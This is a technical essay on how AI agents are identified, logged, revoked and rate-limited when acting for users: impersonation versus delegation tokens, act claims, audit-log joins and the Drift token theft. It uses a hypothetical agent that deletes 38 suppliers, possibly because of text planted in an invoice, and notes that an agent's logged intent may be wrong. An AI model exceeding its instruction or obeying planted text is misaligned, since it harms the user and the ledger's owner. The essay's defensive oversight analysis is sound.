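A company can avoid using Alice's credentials by giving the invoice agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent authenticates with its own secret and receives a token with `invoice-agent` in both `sub` and `client_id`. The ledger reads the name, checks what that account may do, and logs the call. The answers to all four questions are yes, but this is not delegation because nothing in the token identifies Alice.

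The four questions are all about the agent, so they don't reveal whether the user's identity is missing. With a service account, the ledger receives the agent's identity but not Alice's, the reverse of impersonation, so it cannot check whether she has permission to delete suppliers. If the agent serves the whole finance department, the ledger also cannot identify whose instruction led to the deletion. The agent could write "requested by Alice" in a comment field, but that would be another unproven label, since the agent could just as easily write someone else's name.

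South thinks an enhanced service account is the most likely pattern for companies in the near term. The account's token would also carry facts about the agent, such as its model, provider and version. These would help the ledger's owner understand which software made a call, but would not identify the person it worked for. He distinguishes this from an identity derived from a user's session, which keeps the agent separate while tying it to that user's authority.

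A service account is appropriate when the agent is not acting for a particular user, for example when it runs the department's routine nightly check of the ledger for duplicate suppliers. South notes that one agent may alternate between independent work and work for a person. The token from its service account would look the same in both cases, so it would be accurate for the nightly check but would omit Alice when she had asked for something. Jones and colleagues' definitions have no name for that omission. It is not impersonation, because the agent is not pretending to be anyone else.

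### An `act` claim that the ledger ignores

A composite token identifies both Alice and the agent, but if the ledger's software reads only `sub`, it may apply Alice's permissions and log only her name, leaving no record of the agent in the log, as with impersonation.

Jones and colleagues' definition of impersonation contains two tests, which give different results here. The first is whether the agent is indistinguishable from Alice. It is not, because the ledger could read the `act` claim. The second is whether, as far as the recipient is concerned, it is dealing with Alice, and this ledger behaves as if it were. The definitions do not say whether it is impersonation when a recipient could distinguish the agent from Alice but never checks.

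It is most useful to call the token a delegation token and the ledger's treatment of it impersonation in effect, because the owner can then see that the ledger's software has to change and that a new token would not help. Even if the ledger only logged the `act` claim, without using it to allow or refuse requests, the owner could identify the agent's calls afterwards.

Newer rules may not prevent this failure. McGuinness recommends that services check the user and the agent as a pair where security matters, but he does not require the check on every request. He also notes that authorization servers and services have no standard way to advertise support for actor information, and he proposes one. Until something like it is in use, a company that issues composite tokens has to ask each service's operators whether their software reads the claim.

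Some older services cannot read a token that names both the user and the agent. South suggests putting a gateway in front of these services to inspect the token and exchange it for the plain key they expect. The gateway then receives the identities of both the user and the agent, but the older service does not. If the key belongs to Alice's account, the service can identify only Alice. If it belongs to the gateway, the service can identify neither Alice nor the agent. The company can still keep a full record, but only at the gateway.

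### How the cases compare

| Case | Credential of its own? | Named in the token? | Authenticated? | Name read and recorded? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied session cookie or shared personal access token | No | No | No | No name to read | Impersonation |
| Fresh token naming only the user | Yes | No | Perhaps, by the authorization server | No name to read | Impersonation |
| Ordinary OAuth token with `client_id` or `azp` | Yes | Yes, as an application | Depends on the client | Depends on the service | Delegation, if the identifier belongs to one agent |
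| One `client_id` for every copy | Yes | Only the product | Often not | Depends on the service | Delegation to a product |
| `client_id` from open registration | Yes | Yes, with no known owner | At most as the same client as before | Depends on the service | Delegation to an unidentified party |
| Tool server forwarding a token (answers are for the tool server) | No | No | Not to the final service | No name to read | Impersonation by the tool server |
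| Browser agent in the user's session | No | No | No, unless it signs its requests | No, unless the service checks signatures | Impersonation |
| Agent's own service account | Yes | Yes, but the user is missing | Yes | Usually | Neither |
| Composite token with `act` ignored | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the authorization server checked | No | Delegation in the token, impersonation in effect |

The rows for shared and anonymous identifiers are the most open to dispute. Jones and colleagues say that in delegation the agent "still has its own identity", but they do not say whether that identity must belong to one copy of the program or whether anyone must have verified it. They deliberately place no requirements on how the parties establish trust. An engineer could reasonably argue that these arrangements are not delegation because an unverified name is not an identity.

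A stricter definition of delegation would leave these cases without a good name. They are not impersonation, because the ledger can detect that a program is acting for Alice. It is better to call them delegation and state how precisely the token identifies the agent and who verified that identity. A vendor that says only that its agent uses delegation leaves out both facts.

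## What an audit log can show

When the ledger's owner notices that 38 suppliers are missing, they will probably check the ledger's log first. Under impersonation, the log has 1,206 entries between 14:00 and 14:10, all naming Alice, including one that records the deletion at 14:06:31. The owner may be able to trace that entry to the agent, depending on what the ledger recorded besides the user's name.

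### The same deletion in three logs

Suppose the ledger logs the time, the user, the action and an identifier for the credential, but not the credential itself. The entry for the deletion could take any of these forms:

```
Shared session
  14:06:31  user=alice  credential=session-51
            action=suppliers.delete  records=38

Fresh impersonation token
  14:06:31  user=alice  credential=token-88
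            action=suppliers.delete  records=38

Composite token
  14:06:31  user=alice  actor=invoice-agent  credential=token-88
            action=suppliers.delete  records=38
```

| Credential | What the ledger's log establishes | What the investigator has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared session | The call used Alice's session | Whether Alice or a program made the call |
| Fresh impersonation token | The call used a different credential from Alice's browser session, as did 1,199 other calls | That a program held the token, and which program |
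| Composite token | The call used a token that names the invoice agent as acting for Alice | That the agent still had sole possession of the token, and which copy of the agent made the call |

In the log for the fresh impersonation token, the credential identifier separates the entries into a group of 1,200 and a group of 6. The larger group almost certainly came from a program, because a person would not click through supplier pages at two calls a second for ten minutes. The deletion is in that group, so the investigator can attribute it to the program too, even though the ledger's log does not identify the program.

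This works only if the ledger records the credential identifier. If it records only the username, the entry is no better than the one for a shared session. A real log would also be messier, since Alice might have another session on her phone and the agent might renew its token halfway through the job.

### Does impersonation make attribution impossible?

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group that studies threats to agents, states that an agent using a person's credentials is indistinguishable from that person in every audit log. If the agent does something unauthorized, an investigation "cannot determine whether the human or the agent was responsible". Members of the group report seeing credentials shared this way at private equity firms, where AI assistants used partners' credentials to read email and documents for planned acquisitions,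 and at insurers, where agents decided claims while signed in as human adjusters.

South calls the same gap a "black hole for accountability and forensics". He proposes that a gateway or similar checkpoint log both identities from a delegated credential.

The OpenID Foundation describes the log correctly for Alice's shared session, but its conclusion about the investigation is too strong. Investigators can use evidence other than the name in the log, and sometimes that evidence is conclusive. The claim also doesn't apply to a new impersonation token, because issuing one may leave a separate record at the authorization server.

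*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises a more defensible objection. It warns that agents running commands with a user's authorization undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action they later deny. If Alice and the agent share a session, she could delete the suppliers herself and blame the agent. If the agent deleted them, she might be unable to prove it. An investigator who is fairly sure what happened may still lack the proof that a bank or a hospital needs.

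### Joining the log to the issuance record

Signed access tokens in Bertocci's format contain a unique identifier, `jti`. If the ledger logs it and the authorization server keeps a record of the tokens it issues, an investigator can join the two:

1. Find the deletion in the ledger's log and copy the token identifier.
2. Look up the identifier in the authorization server's issuance record.
3. Read which client requested the token, how that client proved its identity and whose token it exchanged.
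4. Search the ledger's log for every other call made with the same token.

If the agent used one token for the whole ten minutes, a single lookup would identify the program behind all 1,200 calls. The log of a fresh impersonation token would then be nearly as informative as that of a composite token, but the owner would need records from a second organization, or at least a second department, to interpret it.

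Amazon's cloud service, AWS, documents a join of this kind for its tool server, the AWS MCP Server. According to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026), the server has supported OAuth since 9 July 2026. AWS logs an event when a user authorizes an agent and another when it issues or refreshes a token. These events contain the agent's client identifier and an identifier for the sign-in session. Calls made with the token carry the same session identifier, so an administrator can trace a call to the agent that the user authorized.

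The method fails for a shared credential because the authorization server never issued the agent anything. It recorded only Alice's sign-in. All 1,206 entries have the same credential identifier, and looking it up leads to Alice.

Tracing a fresh token through the authorization server's record can also fail. The server may have let an anonymous client make the exchange, as in Jones and colleagues' impersonation example, so that the record contains no client name. It may also have deleted the record before anyone noticed that suppliers were missing. Even a complete record shows only which program received the token, so calls made with a stolen bearer token would be traced to the invoice agent. A composite token has the same weakness, because the ledger's own log would list the thief's calls under the agent's name.

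### Address, software and timing

With a shared session, the investigator has to rely on less direct evidence, starting with the network address. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers and Alice works from her office, their calls come from different addresses, which may be enough to settle who deleted the suppliers. If the agent runs on Alice's laptop, their calls come from the same address. Everyone in an office building may also share one external address.

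Most services also log the user-agent string, which is a program's description of itself. ("User agent" is an old web term for browsers and similar software and has nothing to do with AI.) *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, which documents AWS's audit log, includes a sample entry whose string identifies AWS's command-line program, its version and the operating system. That would distinguish a script from a browser, but not Alice typing a command from an agent running the same command on her computer. A browser agent that uses Alice's browser also sends the same string as she does. A program can also send a false string.

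Timing is strong evidence of who made the 1,200 calls as a group, but much weaker evidence of who made the deletion, which was a single call that Alice could have made by selecting 38 suppliers and clicking a button. Even an investigator who knew that the agent made 1,200 of the 1,206 calls could put the chance that it made the deletion at 99.5% only if each call was equally likely to be the deletion. If the agent was mostly correcting addresses and Alice regularly removes old suppliers, that figure is far too high.

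The calls around the deletion may be more helpful. If the session opened the same 38 records one after another, half a second apart, just before deleting them, the agent probably deleted them. An investigator could also ask Alice where she was at 14:06. These checks take a person's time for each suspicious call. With a composite token, the ledger's owner could get the same answer by searching for `actor=invoice-agent`.

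### The agent's own log

The best evidence of who acted in a shared session may be in the agent's own log rather than the ledger. A well-built agent logs the instruction it received, the model's output, each tool call and the response. If its log contains a call to delete 38 suppliers at 14:06:31, with the same supplier numbers as the ledger's entry, the agent almost certainly deleted them.

The two logs are easier to match if they share more than timestamps. AWS's sample entry for a tool call includes an exact copy of the request's parameters, an identifier for the request and another for the session. If the agent's log also kept those identifiers, its entries could be matched exactly to AWS's. However, AWS warns that tool names in its log may differ slightly from those the agent uses (`retrieve_skill` instead of `aws___retrieve_skill`) and that its log files are not in any particular order.

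The bigger difficulty is who has the agent's log. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the log, and the ledger's owner may have no right to see it. The vendor may also have deleted the log, or be reluctant to hand over proof that its product deleted a customer's suppliers. If the agent runs on Alice's laptop, she can probably edit the log, and so can the agent if it has permission to change files there. A log that records no supplier deletion clears the agent only if the log is complete and unaltered.

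The search gets longer when one agent hands work to another. The OpenID Foundation describes a person's request passing through several agents to a final service, which may be able to identify only the last agent. Each agent's log could belong to a different company. The foundation recommends recording the whole path from prompt to action, either within each agent or by sending all agents' traffic through a central gateway. The gateway seems more practical for Alice's employer, which can't rewrite a vendor's agent but can require it to connect through the gateway.

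### How AWS records two parties

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, can record one party or two. In AWS's simplest sample entry, a user named Alice makes a request with her own credentials, and the entry identifies only her. If an agent used those credentials, the entry would contain the same identity information.

Another sample entry does identify two parties. An AWS customer can give an outside software company temporary access to its account. When that company makes a call, the entry shows the customer's role that the call ran under (also named Alice in the sample) and the software company's account number, in a field called `invokedByDelegate`. The customer can filter on this field to find everything the company did. The field resembles the `act` claim, but it identifies a company's account rather than a particular agent, so the entries for a vendor's ten agents could all show the same number.

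A third field, `sourceIdentity`, could also serve the purpose. In AWS, a user can temporarily take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and the log then shows the role as the caller. `sourceIdentity` keeps the original user's name in the entry, even if the user then uses that role to take on another. AWS describes this for users in general rather than for AI agents. But if Alice's employer set up a role that only the invoice agent used, and required the agent to supply Alice's name when taking it on, each entry would identify both of them. The employer would have to prevent the agent from supplying someone else's name.

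The `onBehalfOf` field contains the identifier of the user for whom a program made the call, but nothing about the program. Because of the field's name, a person skimming the log could easily take it as evidence of delegation, even though the entry may show only one party.

AWS also keeps an agent's calls distinguishable when the agent uses a person's existing credentials through AWS's own tool servers. The server forwards the agent's request to the service and adds two marks, one showing that the request came through such a server and the other showing which server. AWS says customers can use these marks to separate AI-driven actions from human ones, both in audit trails and in rules about what to allow. The marks identify the tool server, not the agent, so they do not distinguish between two agents that use the same server.

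The marks also don't cover every agent. AWS adds them automatically on the tool servers it manages, but customers can run their own servers, and an agent can call AWS without a tool server. An unmarked call could therefore have come from a person or an agent, though a mark is still good evidence that a call came through an agent's tools.

### What NIST asks of agent logs

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It calls for logs that link each action to the agent that took it and show the agent's actions, the data it generates and the results. It also calls for a link between the agent and a specific user, so that someone remains accountable. A log entry that names both the agent and the user could supply both links.

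They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, which the ledger cannot do alone because it receives neither. They ask the public how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link an action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

Logging intent is harder than logging actions. Suppose an agent deletes 38 suppliers and logs its intent as "removing duplicates". The ledger can confirm the deletions, but the model wrote the explanation, and the suppliers may not have been duplicates. Tamper-proofing the log would show only that nobody changed the explanation afterwards, not that it was correct.

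The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. But Booth and colleagues posed these matters as questions, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes their paper as a statement of direction with no guidance on implementation. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more.

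The project will also begin with agents inside companies, where the owner has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A company whose vendor will not share the agent's log may therefore have to wait longer for help.

### What a composite entry leaves out

South says that delegated credentials let a log record which agent instance performed an action. The composite entry above cannot identify the instance if every copy of the invoice agent uses the same identifier.

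The entry also does not identify the model. The vendor could have replaced the invoice agent's model that morning without changing the agent's name. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identities of a trained model, an agent (a configured deployment with its own instructions and tools), and a single running process. One agent may run as thousands of processes at once. The OpenID Foundation adds that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently when their instructions differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. An investigator who wanted to know whether a new model caused the deletion would need the vendor's release records.

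The entry also doesn't contain Alice's instruction or the agent's reason for acting as it did. The agent might have deleted the 38 inactive suppliers because it mistook them for duplicates, or because somebody planted text in an invoice telling it to delete them. In both cases the agent would have made the same call with the same token, and the ledger would have logged the same entry.

The company could keep the prompts and the documents the agent read, but this would create a sensitive archive. South notes that the records needed for an audit can also be used to track people across services and build detailed profiles of them. Alice's prompts might include forwarded emails from suppliers who never agreed to have them stored, so the company would have to limit who could read the archive and how long it kept the records.

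A narrower option is to record only the instruction. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns a user's instruction to a shopping agent into a digitally signed record called an Intent Mandate. The user's approval of a particular purchase creates a second signed record. If the user approved the task in advance, the agent can create the second record itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions. A similar record of Alice's instruction for the ledger would prove that she asked the agent to tidy the supplier records, but it would not settle whether "tidy" included deleting 38 of them, unless she had said so explicitly or approved the deletion separately.

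## Revoking an agent's access without cutting off the user

The ledger's owner can stop the agent before finding out why it deleted 38 suppliers. At 14:10 the agent is still making two calls a second, and Alice still has work to do in the same ledger. The owner wants to revoke the agent's access, which means withdrawing it before the credential expires, without affecting Alice's. Whether that is possible depends mostly on whether the agent has its own credential.

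### What an administrator may want to stop

"Stop the agent" can mean three different things to the people who run the ledger and the authorization server:

- **Stop this agent for Alice.** Her agent is misbehaving, but her colleagues' agents are working normally.
- **Stop this agent for everyone.** The vendor has released a faulty update, or someone has broken into its systems.
- **Stop every agent acting for Alice.** She has approved several agents, one of them through a malicious link, and nobody knows yet which one is dangerous.

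In each case, people should be able to keep working by hand. The table shows which kinds of credential allow that.

| Aim | Shared user credential | Fresh impersonation token | Token naming the client | Composite token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop this agent for Alice | Only by withdrawing the credential from Alice too | Yes, if the authorization server recorded which token it gave the agent | Yes | Yes |
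| Stop this agent for everyone | Only by replacing the credential of every user who shared one | Yes, at the authorization server, if the agent has to authenticate there | Yes, if no other program uses the same identifier | Yes, if no other program uses the same name |
| Stop every agent acting for Alice | Only by replacing every credential she has shared | Only if the authorization server can tell agents from her other applications | Yes, with a list of the identifiers that belong to agents | Yes, by refusing tokens with Alice as subject and an agent as actor |

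Revoking a shared credential is sometimes less trouble than the table suggests. If the agent has a copy of Alice's session cookie, the administrator can end the session. Alice loses about a minute signing in again, and the agent does not have her new cookie. But if the agent works inside her browser, it can use the new session too. If it has a personal access token that her monthly report also uses, revoking the token will break the report until she replaces the token there. To stop the agent for everyone, the company would first have to find out which employees had shared a credential with it, probably by asking them.

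These problems come from sharing a credential rather than from impersonation itself. A fresh impersonation token names only Alice, as her browser session does, but it is a separate credential. The authorization server can cancel it, along with any refresh token issued with it, without ending her session. The ledger's owner does not need to know about the agent. A company whose older services cannot read an `act` claim can therefore get much of the benefit by giving every agent its own token. Even a personal access token would work if Alice generated it for the agent and used it for nothing else.

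Naming the agent in its tokens matters more when the ledger's owner has to act alone. Another company may run the authorization server, and its staff may not respond immediately. If the tokens name the invoice agent, the owner can set the ledger to reject any token with that name. If they name only Alice, the owner can reject an individual token by its identifier, but the agent may get a new one.

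Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records, lets administrators control access by application. Its *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions*, written for an earlier version of the product, describes a page that lists every outside application with a current access or refresh token. An administrator can revoke an application's access for one person or for all its current users, but this doesn't stop the application from requesting new tokens. The "Block" button ends all the application's current sessions and prevents new ones until someone unblocks it.

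Stricter rules for new connections may also leave old ones in place. Salesforce announced in *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) that it would block most users from applications their administrators had not installed. Users who had already authorized such an application could generally keep using it.

### Why a delegated token keeps working

A composite token makes it easy to single out the agent, but it doesn't make revocation faster. If the agent exchanges Alice's token for a composite token at 14:00 and the administrator revokes Alice's token at 14:10, the agent will probably keep working.

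Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as "a one-time event" that does not tightly link the input tokens to the output token. The exchange leaves Alice's token valid unless it was single-use, and whatever happens to her token later need not affect the agent's. They say it may be desirable to pass a revocation on to the new token, but they leave this to each deployment. The administrator would have to ask the authorization server's vendor whether its product does this.

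The loose link is useful for an overnight job, which has to continue after Alice signs out. Jones and colleagues expect most exchanges not to produce a refresh token, but they allow one when the agent needs access after the original credential has stopped working. If the agent has a refresh token, an administrator who cancels only its access token achieves little, because the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

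Even revoking both of the agent's tokens may not stop it immediately. A ledger that only checks signatures locally can't detect that a token has been revoked, so it will keep accepting the token until it expires.

If an administrator revokes an agent's access at 14:10, a one-hour token issued at 14:00 still has 50 minutes left. At two calls a second, the agent can make another 6,000 calls if no quota stops it, five times as many as it made before the revocation. A five-minute token would allow at most 600 more calls, and only if the agent had renewed it just before the revocation. On average the token would be halfway through its life, which leaves time for 300 calls. A one-minute token would allow at most 120.

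The ledger's allowance for clock differences would add another 240 calls if it were two minutes. That is a 4% increase on 6,000 calls but a 40% increase on 600, so a company that shortens its tokens' lifetimes should reduce this allowance too.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. The deletion took a single call and happened more than three minutes before anyone intervened. A series of five-minute tokens would have allowed it, just as a one-hour token did.

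### Ways to shorten the delay

Short token lifetimes are the simplest remedy because the ledger's software does not have to change. They also work for impersonation tokens. The agent has to renew its token 12 times an hour instead of once, and revocation takes effect when the authorization server refuses to renew the token. But a brief failure of the authorization server can now interrupt the agent's work.

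With an online check, called token introspection, the ledger queries the authorization server to confirm that a token is still active before acting on it. Jones and colleagues allow the reply to include an `act` claim, so the ledger can get the actor's name even if the token itself is a meaningless string. If the ledger checks every call, revocation takes effect at the next one, but Alice's agent alone would cause 7,200 checks an hour. Reusing each answer for 30 seconds would reduce that to about 120 checks an hour and permit at most 60 calls after revocation. The ledger could also check only before dangerous actions such as deletions, and rely on the signature for everything else.

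The ledger's owner can block the agent just as quickly, without online checks, by adding a deny rule. The rule can refuse every request where the actor is `invoice-agent`, or only those where `invoice-agent` is acting for the subject `alice`. It works no matter how long the token has left before it expires. It doesn't work against impersonation tokens, and the company has to add it at every service the agent can reach. It also fails if the agent goes through a tool server that exchanges the agent's token, because the tool server is then the current actor.

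Event signals save the administrator from visiting each service in turn. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that lets one system notify others of security events, such as a revocation, in close to real time. A service that receives the notice can refuse the token at once if its software can process the notice. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a company's sign-in system order a service to end a particular user account's session. If the agent has no account of its own, a command to end the session on Alice's account could sign her out as well.

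South thinks expiry times are poorly suited to fast-moving agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. Suppose Alice's agent had permission for 1,500 calls. It has made 1,200 by 14:10, so it could make only 300 more, even if nobody managed to revoke its access. The limit has to be chosen well, though, because one that is too low will stop the agent halfway through a legitimate job. Someone also has to count the calls, since a signed token does not change when the agent uses it. The ledger can count its own calls, but a token that works at several services would need a shared count. A limit on calls would have saved the suppliers only if it had applied to deletions separately.

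A sensible combination for Alice's employer would be five-minute tokens, an online check before any deletion, and a deny rule that the ledger's owner can switch on in an emergency. Event signals would be worth adding once the company's agents use more than a few services.

These remedies are harder to apply to tokens that an agent can copy and restrict by itself, such as Macaroons and Biscuits. An agent holding one can make a version with fewer permissions and pass it to a second agent without contacting the authorization server. This is quick and keeps the second agent's permissions narrow, but the server may have no record of the copy. If Alice withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to extend the withdrawal to agents that received copies. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved".

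He also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. After a revocation, the invoice agent may still have its registration and its place on other systems' permission lists, and an attacker who controls it could use these to regain access. To remove the agent, the company deletes its record from the central sign-in system and tells every connected service to do the same. Removal is the right response if the agent itself is compromised, but it would be excessive if the agent only misunderstood an instruction.

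### The stolen Drift tokens

In August 2025, Salesforce had to cut off Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites that hundreds of organizations were using. Its maker, Salesloft, connected it to each customer's Salesforce records and stored the tokens for these connections. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an investigation found that a hacker had been in one of Salesloft's accounts on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June. The hacker also got into Drift's systems on AWS and stole customers' tokens.

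*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, reports that the thieves used the tokens to copy Salesforce data from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers only to "a small number of customers", though 700 may well be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

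On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Because the tokens belonged to an identifiable application, the two companies could revoke them everywhere without closing customers' staff accounts.

This did not prevent anyone from reconnecting Drift. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice that day urged customers to do so and did not mention the theft of the old tokens. At 04:09 UTC on 28 August, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection. Later that day it disabled all of Salesloft's other applications too, and it restored them, without Drift, on 7 September. Customers who relied on those other applications went without the connection for about ten days. Salesforce was more selective in June 2026. According to its *Security Advisory* (2026), it disabled one application, Klue Battlecards,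 after detecting unusual activity.

The revocation came too late to protect Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, according to its timeline of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025). The thieves first got into its Salesforce records on 12 August. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, less time than a five-minute token lasts. They had also stolen refresh tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens would probably not have kept them out for long. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the copying, and Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until 23 August.

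Cloudflare then disabled "the Drift user account" and revoked Drift's client identifier and secrets. Drift evidently had its own account there, so it was closer to a service account than to an agent borrowing one employee's authority. The incident is good evidence for giving each application its own credentials, but it provides little evidence about composite tokens because Salesforce did not need them to cut Drift off.

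Salesforce could revoke only Drift's access to Salesforce, but CyberScoop reports that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google had to revoke those tokens separately. The stolen data also contained other credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of the support cases, where customers sometimes paste them when asking for help, and had to replace them all.

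## Separate rate limits and permissions for the agent

Revoking a token stops an agent that has already caused trouble. The ledger's owner can also limit in advance how many calls the agent can make and what those calls can do. Neither limit works well if the ledger treats Alice and the agent as the same user.

### A quota shared by two callers

Suppose the ledger allows each user 3,000 calls an hour and resets the count on the hour. Alice is unlikely to reach that limit by hand. But if her agent starts making two calls a second at 14:00, it uses up her quota by 14:25. The ledger then rejects calls from both of them for the remaining 35 minutes, and Alice can't even correct an address.

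If the agent had had a separate quota of 1,000 calls, it would have stopped after 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and Alice could have carried on working. The 38 suppliers would still have been deleted, because the deletion came at 14:06:31, on roughly the agent's 780th call. A separate limit on deletions would have prevented this only if it counted records instead of calls, for instance by allowing ten deleted records an hour.

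A separate quota also needs a stable identifier to count calls against. With a fresh impersonation token, the ledger could count calls per token, but the count would restart whenever the agent renewed it. An agent that makes 600 calls on each five-minute token would never reach the 1,000-call quota. A composite token solves this because it names both Alice and the invoice agent, and that pair stays the same when the token is renewed.

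The owner would probably also want to limit the total calls from groups of agents. If every agent gets its own 1,000 calls an hour, Alice can make 10,000 by running ten agents, so her agents need a shared limit. The vendor's product may also need a limit across all its copies, since 300 employees could each be running one.

Sharing a quota also makes it hard to tell who is using it up. GitLab (2026), which runs a site for storing and reviewing code, announced new limits for free accounts from 19 October, counted per user and per top-level group. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) is a programmer's account of what happened next, when more than twenty agent sessions were working on his projects with his personal token. When GitLab began refusing requests, he blamed the agents and started giving them service accounts. GitLab refused requests again the next morning,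 although the agents had been idle all night.

He had one of the agents trace the requests and learned that he had caused the problem himself by opening several code reviews in quick succession. Loading each page took an estimated 25 to 35 further requests, and the refusal message gave the limit as 100 requests a minute.

He still thought the service accounts were right, because running twenty sessions under one identity had made it hard to tell which session did what. A similar mistake could affect Alice's quota. If the ledger's web pages behave like GitLab's, her 6 actions could generate 150 to 210 requests, and an owner who set her quota by counting clicks would lock her out even if no agent were acting for her.

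### GitHub knows the application and counts the user

Naming the agent doesn't protect Alice's quota if the service still counts requests by user, as GitHub does. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, each user can make 5,000 requests an hour. Requests made with her personal access token count toward this limit, as do those from any application she has authorized to act on her behalf. An agent making two requests a second would use up the allowance in about 42 minutes, and her other scripts and applications would then have to wait until the limit resets.

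Some applications, such as those belonging to an organization on GitHub's enterprise plan, get a higher limit of 15,000 requests, but their requests still count toward the user's own limit. In GitHub's example, one of these applications makes 10,000 requests for a user. The application has 5,000 left, but the user's personal access tokens have none.

GitHub has chosen to count the requests an application makes for a user under the user's name, though it evidently has the information to count them separately. When an application posts a comment for a user, GitHub shows the user's picture with the application's badge on it.

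An application can get its own quota by authenticating as itself, with what GitHub calls an installation token. The quota starts at 5,000 requests an hour and can grow with the number of repositories and users. But GitHub then attributes the work to the application instead of the user, as with a service account. To keep the agent from using up the user's quota, a company has to give up attribution to the user. Delegation doesn't require this trade-off, because a service that receives both names can count requests separately for each pair of user and agent, as the ledger could.

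GitHub also has a second set of limits. One comes closer to measuring harm because it counts most requests that only read data as one point and most that create, change or delete something as five. A user may use up to 900 points a minute. Another limit allows about 500 new pieces of content an hour, including those posted through the website, so an agent that posted 500 comments might leave its user unable to add one by hand.

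Services have good reason to enforce some limits. Ian Carlos Campbell reported in Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026) that GitHub's commits (saved sets of code changes) had doubled in that time. The new peak caused capacity failures that led to an outage. GitLab expects its load to grow several times over in 2026 and mentions agents among the workloads it must plan for.

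### Other controls built for people

Many services track each account's normal activity and raise an alarm when it changes suddenly, since a thief may have the password. Alice usually makes about 6 calls in ten minutes. On the day of the deletion, her account made 1,206 in the same amount of time. An alarm might lock the account, which would stop Alice as well. If the security team instead configured the system to accept this traffic, a thief with Alice's password could also make two calls a second without triggering an alarm.

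If Alice and her agent have separate names, the ledger can keep a profile of normal activity for each. Two calls a second would be normal for the agent but suspicious from Alice. A request for payroll records might be suspicious only if it came from the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a signed delegation token that can include an address for logging, so that services can monitor what an agent does for a user and respond to anomalies.

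Defences against bots have a similar problem. Many websites try to block bots, often by refusing programs whose self-description matches a known bot. An agent in Alice's browser doesn't match, so it can enter sites whose owners wanted only human visitors. If the site notices machine-like behaviour, it may block Alice. South and colleagues argue that services could admit agents selectively if each one came with proof of the person behind it. A forum might then let Alice's agent read her messages while still refusing anonymous bots.

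Billing problems are harder to notice. A service that charges a flat fee per employee usually bases that fee on human use, and an agent making two calls a second may cost far more to serve than the fee brings in. If the service charges per call instead, Alice's department gets a bill for 1,206 calls and can't tell how much of it came from the agent. Misattributed usage can also lead people to buy things they don't need. PHP Boy Scout had begun to think a paid subscription was unavoidable when he still believed the agents were using up his limit.

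### Whose rights apply

A request should succeed only if it falls within every set of rights that applies to it. Engineers call the overlap between sets their intersection and write it with the symbol ∩. The two kinds of token allow different intersections:

```
Impersonation:  Alice's rights ∩ scope
Delegation:     Alice's rights ∩ scope ∩ agent's rights
```

The agent's rights are what the ledger's owner allows the invoice agent to do for any user. Suppose the owner lets it read and correct supplier records and draft payments, but not delete anything. Alice may do all of this, including deletion, for her own division. Her agent's token has the scope `suppliers.read suppliers.write`, which covers deletion.

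| Action | Alice may? | In scope? | Agent may? | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a supplier's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Draft a payment | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Correct another division's supplier | No | Yes | Yes | Refused | Refused |

Only the deletion has a different result. The last row shows that the agent's rights never add to Alice's, so she cannot use it to reach records she isn't allowed to access.

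The third set applies only if somebody records the agent's rights and makes the ledger check them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents, would require every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and its inherited authority, as they stand at the time of the request. The timing matters because rights can change after a token is issued. If Alice moved to another division at 14:05, a ledger that relied on her earlier rights would still give her agent access to the old division's suppliers.

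GitHub already applies this intersection to its applications. A token that an application uses for a user has only the permissions that both of them have, so an application with write permission cannot write to a repository that the user can only read. The application must also be installed on the account that holds the repository. GitHub therefore treats the application as separate from the user when it checks permissions, but not when it counts requests toward a rate limit.

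### Does the ledger need to know that an agent is asking?

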